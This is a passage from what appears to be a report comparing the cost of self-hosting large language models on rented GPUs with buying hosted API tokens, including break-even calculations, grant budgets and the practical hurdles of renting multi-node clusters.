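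|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B300s, CoreWeave, interruptible | $43.20 | 1,200 | 667 |
| 8 B300s, Nebius, on-demand | $76.00 | 2,111 | 1,173 |
| 16 B200s, Nebius, on-demand | $136.00 | 3,778 | 2,099 |
| 8 B300s, CoreWeave, on-demand | $150.40 | 4,178 | 2,321 |

Lambda's test had four input tokens per output token, so its 298 tokens per second should be compared with the 2,099 in the last column. At that speed, self-hosting costs seven times as much as buying the tokens, even if the GPUs run constantly. The test ran K3 rather than K3.1 Pro, with an early version of vLLM and only 32 parallel requests, so a better-tuned setup should narrow the gap. The older GPUs do far worse. Hyperstack got 14 tokens per second from four parallel requests on its 32 H100s. That works out to about $1,270 per million output tokens, while Moonshot AI charges $15 for K3.

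Renting eight B300s from Nebius for a full month costs $55,480, which would buy about 5.5 billion output tokens from the hosted service. If the node can generate 3,000 tokens per second, it has to be busy 70% of the time to break even. The example evaluation uses 20 million tokens, less than half a percent of the break-even amount. Batch prices raise that amount by two thirds. Discounts for repeated prompts also make the hosted service cheaper. The input for sampling 100 answers to one 100,000-token prompt would normally cost $20, but it costs about $2 at K3.1 Pro's cached price of $0.20 per million tokens.

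API prices for cheaper models are even harder to beat. Solvimon lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at $1.98 per million output tokens outside peak hours, so eight H200s at $43.20 an hour would have to generate about 6,000 tokens per second to match that price. Academic groups will almost never save money on plain text generation by hosting these models. They pay for hosting to get access to activations and control over the exact version.

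### What a grant can buy, and what it can't

At on-demand prices, a $10,000 compute grant would pay for the probe study eight times or the K3.1 Pro evaluation twice. It would buy only 66 hours on CoreWeave's on-demand B300s. Most of these prices exclude tax. A university that can't reclaim a 21% value-added tax would pay almost $6,000 for the K3.1 Pro evaluation.

Academic computing centres usually allocate GPU-hours instead of money. The probe study needs 192 H200-hours, the K3.1 Pro evaluation 504 B300-hours and the four-bit study 264 H100-hours. None of these is a large request, but the type of GPU matters more than the number of hours. An allocation of 5,000 hours on 40 GB A100s would not help much with K3.1 Pro, because holding the weights alone would take at least 40 of those GPUs at once.

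A group may have to rent more GPUs than its model needs. On its public price list, CoreWeave rents H100s, H200s, B200s and B300s only in nodes of eight. The quantized Mistral Large 4 needs four B200s, which cost $36.55 an hour at Verda, but at CoreWeave the group would have to rent eight for $115.04 an hour.

Models that need two nodes are harder to plan for because the nodes must have a fast link. Lambda sells linked B200s in groups of 16 or more for at least two weeks, so the smallest order costs about $53,000, while one day at the same rate would cost $3,786. Verda rents linked nodes by the hour with no minimum, at $146 an hour for 16 B200s, but a listed price doesn't guarantee that the machines are available. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares trying to rent a cluster to trying to buy drugs. For K3 and K3.1 Pro, the difficulty of renting linked nodes is a strong reason, besides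 the lower price, to look for one B300 node instead of two B200 nodes.

Running these models also takes skills that many research groups lack. NVIDIA's recipe for V4 Pro requires a working Kubernetes cluster (software for managing programs across many machines). The model won't start if the group downloads the checkpoint meant for the other type of GPU. According to Lambda's K3 guide, GPUs on ordinary B200 nodes freeze the first time they exchange data between nodes unless certain options are set. An experienced engineer may fix this in minutes, but a beginner could lose a day, at $136 an hour or more.

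Staff time can also cancel the savings from a cheaper setup. Offloading saves $1,000 in the probe study, but a week of an engineer's salary to write and test the loop probably costs more than that. The work is worthwhile if the group reuses the loop for several studies, or if a student wants to learn how the model runs anyway.
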